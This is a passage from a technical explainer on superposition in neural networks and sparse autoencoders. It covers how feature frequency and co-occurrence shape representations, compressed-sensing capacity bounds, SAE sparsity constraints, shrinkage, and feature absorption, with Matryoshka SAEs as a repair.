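Ignoring a feature adds its average squared strength to the loss. When both features in an antipodal pair are active, only the difference between their strengths remains, so each reading is off by the weaker strength. The merged arrangement assigns each feature half of their total strength, which gives an average loss of 1/6 when one is active and 1/12 when both are.

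The antipodal pair is the cheapest of the three when $q/3 < p/3 - q/4$, which simplifies to

$$\frac{q}{p} < \frac{4}{7}$$

The left side is the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. The condition depends on $p$ only through this ratio, so rarity by itself doesn't matter. But if the features are independent, $q = p^2$ and the ratio is $p$. The condition then looks like a requirement that each feature fire on fewer than 57% of inputs, even though it actually limits how often one feature fires when the other does.

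The difference can be very large. The losses below are in thousandths.

| Firing pattern | Ignore one | Merge | Antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on 1% of inputs, independent | 3.33 | 3.31 | 0.03 |
| Each on 1%, always together | 3.33 | 0.83 | 3.33 |
| Each on 40%, independent | 133 | 93 | 53 |
| Each on 40%, never together | 133 | 133 | 0 |

Two features that each fire on 40% of inputs are hardly sparse, but they can share a dimension without interference if they never fire together. An antipodal pair is useless for two features that always fire together, even if each fires on only 1% of inputs and is therefore very sparse by the paper's definition. Rarity still matters when many features must fit in limited space, because ignoring a rare feature does little harm.

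Elhage and colleagues studied this case for independent features and found that trained models jumped between leaving out the extra feature, giving it the whole dimension and forming an antipodal pair. Their calculation didn't include the merged arrangement. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case exactly for models without biases and found that merging is the best arrangement when both features are common and important. That agrees with the 57% threshold above.

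### Features that fire together or never do

The paper's correlation experiments separate how rare features are from how often they occur together. To build a correlated set, Elhage and colleagues used a single random draw to turn all of its features on or off together, and drew each feature's strength separately. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature can be active at a time.

Trained models placed the members of each pair at right angles when a plane held two correlated pairs of features, and opposite each other when the pairs were anti-correlated. With three correlated pairs, not every pair can have a right angle, and the models placed partners side by side in a hexagon, which independent features don't form. Placing partners side by side is probably better than placing them opposite each other because a positive overlap exaggerates a feature that is present, whereas a negative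 overlap can erase it.

The pattern is clearer with more dimensions. Given two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the model represented the features within each set in directions nearly perpendicular to one another, so all of the significant overlap was between the two sets. Someone who looked only at inputs from one set would see ten features in ten dimensions and could safely use principal component analysis. Whether a layer appears to use superposition can therefore depend on the inputs. Elhage and colleagues don't think this solves the problem for interpretability, because claims about a model's safety have to hold for all inputs, not just a narrow sample.

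When dimensions are scarce, correlated features can also collapse into one direction that represents their sum, as in the merged arrangement above. In an experiment with three correlated pairs, how many pairs collapsed depended on how often each pair fired.

| Share of inputs on which a pair is active | Collapsed pairs |
|---|---|
| up to about 5% | none |
| about 5% to 15% | one |
| about 15% to 20% | two |
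| about 25% to 50% | three |

Rarity matters here, even though partners fire together at every frequency. This is probably because the three pairs are independent of each other. As the pairs get rarer, two of them are less often active at once, which leaves more room to keep partners apart.

A more recent experiment, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), comes close to varying co-occurrence alone. It uses two sets of 100 features. Each input has exactly two active features, chosen at random from one of the sets, so L0 is always 2 and features from different sets never co-occur. If both sets are equally likely, each feature is active on 1% of inputs. Any given pair from the same set is active together on about 0.01% of inputs, roughly the same rate as if the features were independent.

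Firing frequency and L0 therefore do not vary, and pairs of features differ only in whether they can co-occur. In the trained model, dot products between features from different sets varied more than those between features from the same set, and some were very large and negative. Olah and colleagues describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it, but the result matches the antipodal calculation's prediction.

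### When some features are more common than others

Real features surely differ in frequency. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features that each fire on 5% of inputs, which a model with two dimensions arranges as a regular pentagon. When they varied the frequency of one feature, the other four moved away from it as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, firing on roughly 2% of inputs, the best solution changed abruptly to one that drops the rare feature and arranges the other four as two antipodal pairs.

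Making one feature rarer can push it out of superposition, because it mostly reduces the benefit of representing that feature. Making all features rarer, by contrast, reduces interference everywhere.

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave each feature a different frequency. With five features in two dimensions, the model never represented all five, and in many runs it represented about three. For 80 features in 20 dimensions, Jain reports the norm of $W$, whose square is roughly the number of represented features.

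| Frequencies | Norm of $W$ | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7.55 | 57 |
| Most important features most common | 4.98 | 25 |
| Most important features rarest | 6.60 | 44 |
| Random | 5.75 | 33 |
| Unequal, with equal importance | 6.43 | 41 |

This informal post doesn't give the average frequency in each run, so unequal frequencies may not account for the whole gap. Still, the order makes sense. When the most important features are also the most common, importance and frequency both increase their share of the available space, leaving little for the others.

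In the runs with equal importance, the most common features were often the ones left out, which surprised Jain. One commenter suggested that common features take up so much room that dropping one makes space for several rare ones. Another suggested that the bias accounts for features that are nearly always present. The arithmetic supports the second idea. If the model leaves out a feature but sets its bias to the feature's average value, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. This loss is 1/12 for a feature that is always active, the same as for one active on a third of inputs. Leaving out very common features may therefore add fairly little loss.

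In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) started their theory from the distribution of feature frequencies to explain why language models' loss falls so regularly as they grow. Their toy model is nearly the same as the one above, but feature $i$ has its own frequency $p_i$, and strengths range from 0 to 2. They usually kept mean L0, the sum of the $p_i$, at 1.

They could also change the amount of superposition without changing the data, by adjusting weight decay, which normally shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. The model represented only about as many features as it had dimensions under strong weight decay, but nearly all of the features under negative weight decay, which pushes every $W_i$ towards length 1. The feature frequencies hardly affected how many features it represented. Sparse data make superposition worthwhile, but the amount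 in a network also depends on how it was trained.

When superposition is weak, the loss is about $4/3$ times the total frequency of the ignored features, since $4/3$ is the average squared strength of an active feature. The loss then depends heavily on the shape of the frequency distribution. If the frequency $p_i$ of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the loss falls roughly as $m^{-(\alpha - 1)}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. With $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the dimensions reduces the loss by only 13%.

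When superposition is strong, the model represents almost every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between feature vectors. The average squared overlap is about $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, so doubling $m$ roughly halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this for power-law, exponential and linearly declining feature frequencies, though the loss fell faster when common features were much more common than the rest. Changing mean L0 didn't affect how quickly the loss fell as $m$ increased.

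They report that four families of open language models match the strong case. If so, how loss falls with model size is weak evidence about how sparse those models' features are, because many different frequency distributions would produce the same curve.

### The compressed-sensing bound

How many features could a layer hold? Compressed sensing offers a limit. To recover a list of $n$ numbers, at most $k$ of them nonzero, from $m$ measurements, one needs

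$$m = \Omega\big(k \log(n/k)\big)$$

The $\Omega$ means that $m$ must be at least some constant times the expression in brackets.

To apply this to the toy model, Elhage and colleagues assume that the model rebuilds every such list with a small enough error and that $W$ roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Someone could then take the model's output, keep the $k$ largest entries and adjust their strengths until they reproduce $h$ exactly. That procedure is a compressed-sensing algorithm, so a known lower bound for such algorithms also applies to the toy model.

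The bound contains a count per input, $k$, while the toy model has a frequency per feature, $1 - S$. If the frequency stays fixed, $k$ grows in proportion to the number of features, as $(1-S)n$. Substituting this gives

$$m = \Omega\big(-n(1-S)\log(1-S)\big)$$

The formulas look similar but imply very different capacities. In the table, the number of features grows from 10,000 to a million. At the start, each feature fires on 0.1% of inputs, so about ten are active at a time. The last column omits the unknown constant and uses natural logarithms.

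| Features | What stays fixed | Active per input, $k$ | Firing frequency | $k \ln(n/k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | (starting point) | 10 | 0.001 | 69 |
| 1,000,000 | count per input | 10 | 0.00001 | 115 |
| 1,000,000 | firing frequency | 1,000 | 0.001 | 6,900 |

If the number of features active at once is fixed, a hundred times as many features need only 1.7 times as many dimensions. Solving for the number of features gives $n = k e^{m/k}$, so it can grow almost exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the frequency of each feature is fixed instead, the same increase needs a hundred times as many dimensions, and the number of features per dimension is limited to about 145 at a frequency of 0.001 and 1,090 at 0.0001.

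People often cite exponential packing as a reason to expect enormous numbers of features in a language model. That argument works only if the number of active features per input stays small as the total number of features grows. Each feature must therefore get rarer on average, not just be rare. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues with equally important features and a fixed $S$, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of represented features, which is the linear packing that the fixed-frequency version allows.

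Real features could fall between these cases, since newly added ones are probably rarer than the ones already there. Suppose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, as word frequencies roughly are. Going from 10,000 features to a million then raises mean L0 from 10 to only about 14.7, and the bound from 69 to about 160. This is much closer to the fixed-count case than to the fixed-frequency case. But the answer depends on the frequencies of the rarest features, which nobody has measured in a real model.

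Mean L0 is also an average, whereas the bound assumes a maximum of $k$ active features. The difference is minor when there are many rare, independent features. If the mean is 10, more than 20 are active on only about 0.2% of inputs. But if the same features come in bundles of 100 that always fire together, mean L0 can still be 10 while at least 100 features are active on nearly 10% of inputs. A calculation with $k = 10$ or even $k = 20$ fails on all of those inputs.

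The bound is a limit on superposition, and a network may fall far short of it. Recovery algorithms can search for the best combination of active features, while the toy model has only one matrix and a ReLU. With 10,000 random feature directions in 69 dimensions, ten active features of strength 1 cause interference on every absent feature with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{10/69} = 0.38$, so more than 900 absent features would read above 0.5. To avoid this, a single layer would need many more than 69 dimensions, or a much better arrangement of directions than a random one.

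### Computing with superposed features

Besides models that only store features, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses one neuron for a feature's positive values and another for its negative values, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. When features fired on 30% of inputs or more, each neuron served one feature. A few neurons began to mix features at 10%, and at 0.1% all of them were heavily mixed. The features were again independent and equally common, so it's impossible to tell whether mixing increased because mean L0 fell from 30 to 0.1 or because pairs of features co-occurred less.

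Theoretical work on superposition usually states the number of active features explicitly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits Hänni and colleagues with a proof that superposition can help a network emulate circuits efficiently. Proofs of this kind typically assume that at most $s$ features are active on any input. This limit is convenient because errors from different active features add up, and $s$ caps how many features can contribute. It applies to each row of the feature table, like $k$ in compressed sensing. Measuring firing frequency, or even mean L0, doesn't establish the limit without some information about how much L0 varies.

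### Heavy tails instead of zeros

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, reached superposition from a different premise. They defined a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives,

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

and proved that the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2. A model should then keep giving capacity to whichever feature reduces the loss most. If the first bit of capacity is the most useful, several features share a dimension. If each extra bit is *more* useful than the last, every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

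Which of these happens depends on the data. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best bias, the expected loss is

$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

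where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the strengths. The sum over single features measures how well the network captures each feature's contribution, and the sum over pairs is interference. A high kurtosis makes interference relatively unimportant. If $\kappa$ is 3 or less, superposition never occurs in this model. Above 3, features share dimensions if their importance is between $2\lambda/(\kappa - 1)$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a cut-off that depends on how many dimensions are available.

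Rare features have high kurtosis, so this seems to match the usual account of superposition. If a feature's strength is uniformly distributed when it is active, $\kappa$ is above 3 whenever the feature fires on fewer than 60% of inputs. At a frequency of 1%, $\kappa$ is 180, and superposition extends to features with as little as about 1% of the importance $\lambda$.

But the always-active Laplace variables discussed earlier have a kurtosis of 6, so features with that distribution can share dimensions too, even though their L0 is as high as it can be. For superposition, the model requires strengths that are usually close to zero and occasionally large.

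The argument also needs the features to be independent. In general, the weight on the overlap of features $i$ and $j$ is $2E[x_i^2 x_j^2]$, which equals 2 only because independent features with variance 1 make the expectation 1. If two features always fire together on a share $p$ of inputs, with independent strengths, the expectation is $1/p$. As the features become rarer, the penalty for overlap then grows as fast as the kurtosis, so rarity no longer favours sharing. The two features in one dimension behaved the same way.

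The exact threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic network. In similar experiments with other activation functions, Scherlis and colleagues saw the same general pattern. Common features switched abruptly between getting no dimension and getting a full one, and rare features shared dimensions more gradually. The size of the region with superposition varied with the activation function and the task.

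### Estimating superposition from an SAE

In a toy model, one can look at $W$ and see how many features it represents. For a real network, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues propose an estimate based on SAE latents in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They add up each latent's activation over a sample of inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent $i$ a share $p_i$, which here is a share of activation and not a firing frequency. The number of effective features $F$ and the amount of superposition $\psi$ are

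$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = F/N$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. If 1,000 latents have equal shares, $F$ is 1,000. In a layer with 500 neurons, $\psi$ is then 2, which Bereska and colleagues read as two virtual neurons for each real one.

The test of the estimate used 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, trained at many levels of $S$, and an SAE with 40 latents trained on each model. The SAE estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values from $W$. An alternative based on the size of the SAE's weights failed badly.

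Although the measure comes from a sparse autoencoder, it contains very little information about sparsity because its formula uses only column totals. $F$ doesn't change if every latent fires a tenth as often, or if latents that fired independently start firing together, even though the second change could make the interference between them much worse. $F$ measures roughly how many latents share the total activation and how evenly, but not whether the interference from their overlap is tolerable.

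The measure $\psi$ can also disagree with the usual definition of superposition. Suppose five features have activation shares of 90%, 2.5%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 2.5%, and a layer represents all of them with two neurons. Their directions have to overlap, so this is superposition. But $F$ is only 1.6 and $\psi$ is 0.8, which counts as no superposition. Conversely, in a layer where activations can be negative, an SAE may use two opposite latents for each of $N$ perpendicular directions, which would give a $\psi$ of 2 without any superposition.

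Other problems come from the SAE itself. On a task that combines several parity problems, Bereska and colleagues found that $F$ levelled off as they widened the dictionary when the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1. At 0.01, $F$ kept rising, which they attribute to the SAE splitting single features into several latents. At 10, the penalty suppressed the latents altogether. Poor reconstruction can lower the estimate, and spurious latents can raise it. They recommend using $F$ to compare networks under identical SAE settings rather than as a literal count.

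That advice seems right for their language-model result. They report that 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes in an early layer of Pythia-70M. The text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, about 11 times the number of neurons, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times. Either number suggests a lot of superposition, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact value.

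Some of their other results bear more directly on whether superposition needs sparse features. They progressively reduced the number of dimensions in small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. The number of effective features fell too, $\psi$ stayed at or below about 1, and the models eventually stopped working. Bereska and colleagues suggest that such tasks use the same features on nearly every input, so overlap would cause too much interference. This fits the theory, but they didn't vary how often the features were active, so some other property of these tasks could be responsible.

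They also tested a prediction about adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Elhage and colleagues had found that toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to these inputs as superposition formed, and suggested that training against such attacks should reduce superposition. In the new experiments, this training increased the number of effective features up to twofold in image classifiers with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in those with ten.

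All the SAEs in this comparison used an L1 coefficient of 0.1, but the same coefficient is a harsher penalty when activations are small than when they are large. If adversarial training changed the typical size of a layer's activations, $F$ could rise or fall even if the features stayed the same. Rescaling every layer's activations to the same average length before training the SAE would rule out this explanation.

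## Choosing the sparsity constraint for training

An SAE needs a rule that keeps most of its latents inactive. The common rules restrict the overall total of the table of strengths, its rows or its columns, so each builds a definition of sparsity into training. Most also favor using fewer latents per input, which an SAE can sometimes achieve by merging features it should separate.

### What each rule fixes

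In this table, $z_j$ is the strength of latent $j$, and a batch is a group of $B$ inputs that the SAE processes together.

| Constraint | Rule | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | add $\lambda \sum_j z_j$ to the error | the price of a unit of strength |
| TopK | on each input, keep the $k$ largest strengths and zero the rest | the count in every row |
| BatchTopK | keep the $B \times k$ largest strengths in the batch | the average count per row |
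| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | zero $z_j$ unless it exceeds the latent's own threshold $\theta_j$, and add $\lambda$ for each active latent | the price of an active latent |
| Feature choice | for each latent, keep its $m$ largest strengths in the batch | the count in every column |
| Mean-activation penalty | penalise each latent whose average strength differs from a target $\rho$ | the average strength in every column |

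In the two penalties with a $\lambda$, this coefficient sets the strength of the penalty but doesn't fix the number of active features, so a researcher who wants a mean L0 of 50 has to try several values of $\lambda$. TopK and BatchTopK let the researcher set the mean L0 directly.

The invented six-token table shows the difference between TopK and BatchTopK. Suppose its entries are the strengths an encoder has computed, the feature directions are perpendicular, and $k$ is 2. TopK drops two of the four strengths for "Canada" and one each for "Chile" and "Mexico", while "river" and "walked" have only one strength each and leave one of their two slots unused. The total squared error over the six tokens is 0.71. BatchTopK keeps the 12 largest strengths across all six tokens, so it drops only the two 0.1s in the "Chile" row, for a total error of 0.02.

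A latent's activity on one text shouldn't depend on the other texts in the batch. After training, users of BatchTopK therefore switch to one fixed threshold, set to give the intended average number of active latents. In the example, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would work. Balagansky and colleagues tried this switch on SAEs trained with TopK or BatchTopK. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, fell from 0.858 to 0.851 for TopK and rose by about 0.001 for BatchTopK.

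JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which makes sense if latents have different typical activations. An activation of 0.3 could be noise on one latent and a clear signal on another. The number of active latents changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. Training instead uses an approximate gradient near each threshold.

Feature-choice SAEs, which Ayonrinde proposed in 2024, limit the number of tokens per latent (columns) instead of the number of latents per token (rows). With a quota of two tokens per latent, "noun" in the example would lose three of its five activations. Equal quotas suit features that are equally common, but they would rule out the dense latents that Sun and colleagues traced to real structure in Gemma 2.

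The penalty on mean activation is older and comes from autoencoders whose units have outputs between 0 and 1. If $\hat\rho_j$ is the average output of unit $j$, the usual form adds a multiple of

$$\sum_j \left[\rho \ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}\right]$$

to the loss. The sum is zero when every unit's average equals the target. With a target of 0.05, a unit that outputs 1 on 5% of inputs satisfies it, but so does a unit that outputs 0.05 on every input and is never off.

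### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also makes active latents too weak. Take a feature with true strength $a$ whose direction is perpendicular to the others. If the SAE gives it strength $z$, the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. At the true strength, a small reduction in $z$ costs almost nothing in reconstruction but still saves on the penalty, so some shrinkage always pays.

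An L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its strength. A latent that fires at its full strength $a$ therefore adds $\lambda$, while one that stays silent adds $a^2$ in error. The loss is lowest when the latent fires at full strength whenever $a$ exceeds $\sqrt\lambda$. The two penalties give quite different codes for "Canada".

| | country | North America | noun | starts with C |
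|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| L0 penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the L1 code, the strongest entry shrinks by 17% and the weakest by 67%, which distorts the features' relative strengths as well as their sizes.

On Pythia 70M, Chaudhry and colleagues measured magnitude losses of up to about 25% for an ordinary L1 SAE with a mean L0 of 22. TopK and BatchTopK avoid this problem because they don't penalize activation strength, but a latent that is never selected gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it can stay dead. Large TopK SAEs usually have an auxiliary loss to revive such latents.

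Chaudhry and colleagues tried to improve the L1 penalty instead. Their adaptive elastic net SAE gives each latent its own L1 weight, based on a running average of its activation, and adds a small penalty on squared activations for stability. Results on Pythia 70M were mixed.

| | TopK | Adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents, L0 about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Dead latents, L0 about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
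| Explained variance, L0 about 32 | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Magnitude preserved, L0 about 128 | 95% | 88% |

So the new penalty still shrinks strengths more than TopK does. On Llama 3.1 8B, at an L0 of about 32, it cut the share of dead latents from 88% to 55%, but explained variance fell from 0.51 to 0.20, a very large drop. The comparison also puts TopK at a disadvantage, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every SAE without the auxiliary loss.

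The penalty's weighting could also be a problem for rare features. A latent whose average strength is 1% of the most active group's receives ten times the penalty per unit of strength. A rarely active feature has a low average even if it is strong whenever it appears, so the penalty shrinks it more than it shrinks a common feature.

### Two features and a third latent

A sparsity constraint that counts active latents, regardless of how strongly they activate, can still favour the wrong dictionary. Demian Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that training can reward SAEs for learning common combinations of features instead of the individual features.

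Suppose two independent features with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each active on half of inputs, always at strength 1. One latent per feature reconstructs them perfectly, with a mean L0 of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Reconstruction is also perfect if a third latent, with direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$, fires when both features are active and the other two latents fire only when their feature is active alone. Each of the three then fires on a quarter of inputs, so mean L0 falls to 0.75. The third latent needs strength $\sqrt2$ to reconstruct $f_1 + f_2$, so the average total strength falls from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.41 = 0.85.

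A single encoder layer can produce this code. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activation's components along the two directions,

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad z_3 = \sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The sparser code is less faithful to the features, which distorts measurements of how often they are active and how often they occur together. Features that are active on 50% of inputs appear as latents that fire on only 25%, and no two of these latents ever fire together, even though the features are independent.

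The reduction in the SAE's mean L0 depends on how often the features occur together. If each feature is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs and both are active on a fraction $q$, mean L0 falls from $2p$ to $2p - q$, a relative reduction of $q/(2p)$.

| Firing pattern | L0, one latent per feature | L0 with a "both" latent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on 50%, independent | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Each on 1%, independent | 0.02 | 0.0199 | 0.5% |
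| Each on 1%, always together | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50% |

For rare, independent features, the incentive nearly disappears. Rare features that usually come together get no such protection.

A combined latent also takes up a place in the dictionary that another feature might need. In Till's example, the SAE has only three latents, and the model has a third feature that is rarer than the other two. Suppose an L0 penalty adds 0.2 to the loss for each active latent, and the third feature, also of strength 1, is active on a share $r$ of inputs. Using the spare latent for this feature lowers the loss by $0.8r$, since it replaces an error of 1 with a penalty of 0.2. Using it for the combination of the two common features lowers the loss by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The combination lowers the loss more whenever the third feature is active on less than 6.25% of inputs, and the SAE then misses that feature completely.

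The combined latent helps less when the two features vary in relative strength. If their strengths are 1 and 0.6, the combined latent can reconstruct 0.6 of each, but the first feature's own latent must supply the remaining 0.4, so two latents are active again. Till expected a wide SAE to handle this by learning several combined latents for different proportions.

One commenter extended the argument to an SAE with unlimited latents, which could have one for every possible input. It would achieve perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1 but reveal nothing about the data's structure. Till doubted that a single-layer encoder could keep the latents for neighbouring inputs from activating too. That is probably right, but it means that the encoder's limitations, rather than the sparsity objective, prevent this outcome.

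### Absorption

Hierarchies create a stronger incentive than independent features do. Suppose an "animal" feature is active on 30% of inputs and a "dog" feature on 10%, and every dog is an animal. With one latent for each feature, mean L0 is 0.4. If the "animal" latent is inactive on dogs and the "dog" latent also represents the animal direction, mean L0 falls to 0.3. The average total strength falls from 0.4 to 0.34, and reconstruction is still perfect.

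This merger needs no extra latent, so it displaces nothing else in the dictionary. The percentage saving in L0 also doesn't shrink when the features are rarer. If the frequencies are 0.3% and 0.1% instead, the saving is still 25%, because it depends only on the share of animals that are dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It is easy to miss because the "animal" latent still looks right on nearly every example that activates it, and the errors are in the examples where it should fire but doesn't.

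They proved that it lowers the L1 loss by considering a whole range of solutions. For a parent direction $f_1$ and a child direction $f_2$, a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent the child's latent absorbs:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When both features are active at strength 1, the parent latent has strength $1-\delta$ and the child latent has strength 1. The output is $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, so the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The total strength on these inputs is $2 - \delta$, so full absorption has the lowest penalty.

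The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which artificially lowers the child's strength. But the conclusion still holds if all decoder directions have length 1. The total strength is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

Chanin and colleagues checked this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 SAE with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs where both were active.

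Absorption was partial when the data was less regular. When the parent's strength varied slightly around 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 on an input with both features at strength 1, and did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another run, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were active. A latent can therefore fire on the right inputs and still understate the feature's strength on some of them.

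A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, so absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. That test used $k = 2$ on data with an average of 2.14 active features, and the slightly low $k$ may have contributed to the absorption, since too low an L0 can cause feature mixing by itself.

### Absorption in language models

To find absorption in a real model, researchers need a feature whose presence they can check on every token. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to give that letter and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to find the direction that represents each letter.

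In one Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, a latent that appears to mean "starts with S" doesn't fire on "short". A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "S" direction.

The model also uses that contribution. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for the letter S dropped far more than when they removed any other latent. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from the latent.

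Their absorption rate applies the same idea to many words. They took the words on which the probe correctly detected the letter and calculated the fraction on which all of the letter's main latents were inactive and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B.

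This rate probably understates the problem because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. Other papers use looser versions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces the test on the model's answer with a measure of each latent's share of the probe direction, and reports partial and full absorption separately. Absorption rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

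Absorption would also explain Dorrell's result for GPT-2 small, where no latent fired only when another did.

Limiting how often each latent can fire doesn't obviously help. Suppose that animals appear in 30% of inputs and dogs in 10%, and that a feature-choice SAE allows every latent to fire on 20% of inputs. The "animal" latent must then miss a third of all animals. Missing the dogs adds the least reconstruction error, because the "dog" latent can also represent "animal" on those inputs. Quotas of 30% for "animal" and 10% for "dog" would let the "animal" latent fire on every animal, but setting them requires knowing the true frequencies in advance.

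### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, made absorption expensive by asking part of the dictionary to work alone. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$ and so on:

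$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert^2$$

Training also includes the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. The constraint on activity can be any of those above, and Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK for their main experiment.

In this example, the inner dictionary contains "animal" and the outer one contains "dog". The activation for a dog is the sum of two perpendicular directions, each of strength 1. The inner dictionary has an error of 1 if the "animal" latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Dogs make up 10% of inputs, so absorption adds 0.1 to the average error. It reduces an L0 penalty by only $0.1\lambda$, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ is above 1.

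On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the effect on first letters was large.

| At a mean L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. When Bussmann and colleagues ran the model on the reconstructed activations, its prediction loss was comparable with its loss on other SAEs' reconstructions at higher L0s, so the lost variance may not affect the model's predictions much.

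That looks like a good tradeoff for anyone who needs latents to work as detectors. But the nested loss protects a parent only if a cut falls between it and its child. The largest of the five groups contains 34,816 latents, and a parent in that group gets no protection if its child is there too. Choosing the cuts at random during training would avoid this problem, although Bussmann and colleagues got slightly better scores with fixed cuts.

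The inner dictionary can also distort the parent's direction. In the example, a third of animals are dogs, so tilting a lone "animal" latent towards "dog" reduces its error. If the latent activates equally strongly on every animal and the two reconstruction errors count equally, the best direction is "animal" plus a fifth of "dog". This could explain some small overlaps in the toy model of Bussmann and colleagues, where the Matryoshka SAE's latents otherwise closely matched the true directions.

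### Other repairs

Till proposed a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. Absorption and combined latents both create similar directions. For example, the absorbed "dog" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "animal". In a commenter's quick test on a one-layer model, such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828 at an L0 of about 17 or 18. The drop was small, but the test didn't establish whether the latents matched individual features any better. The penalty is also based on the assumption that real features have nearly perpendicular directions, and it would push apart any that don't.

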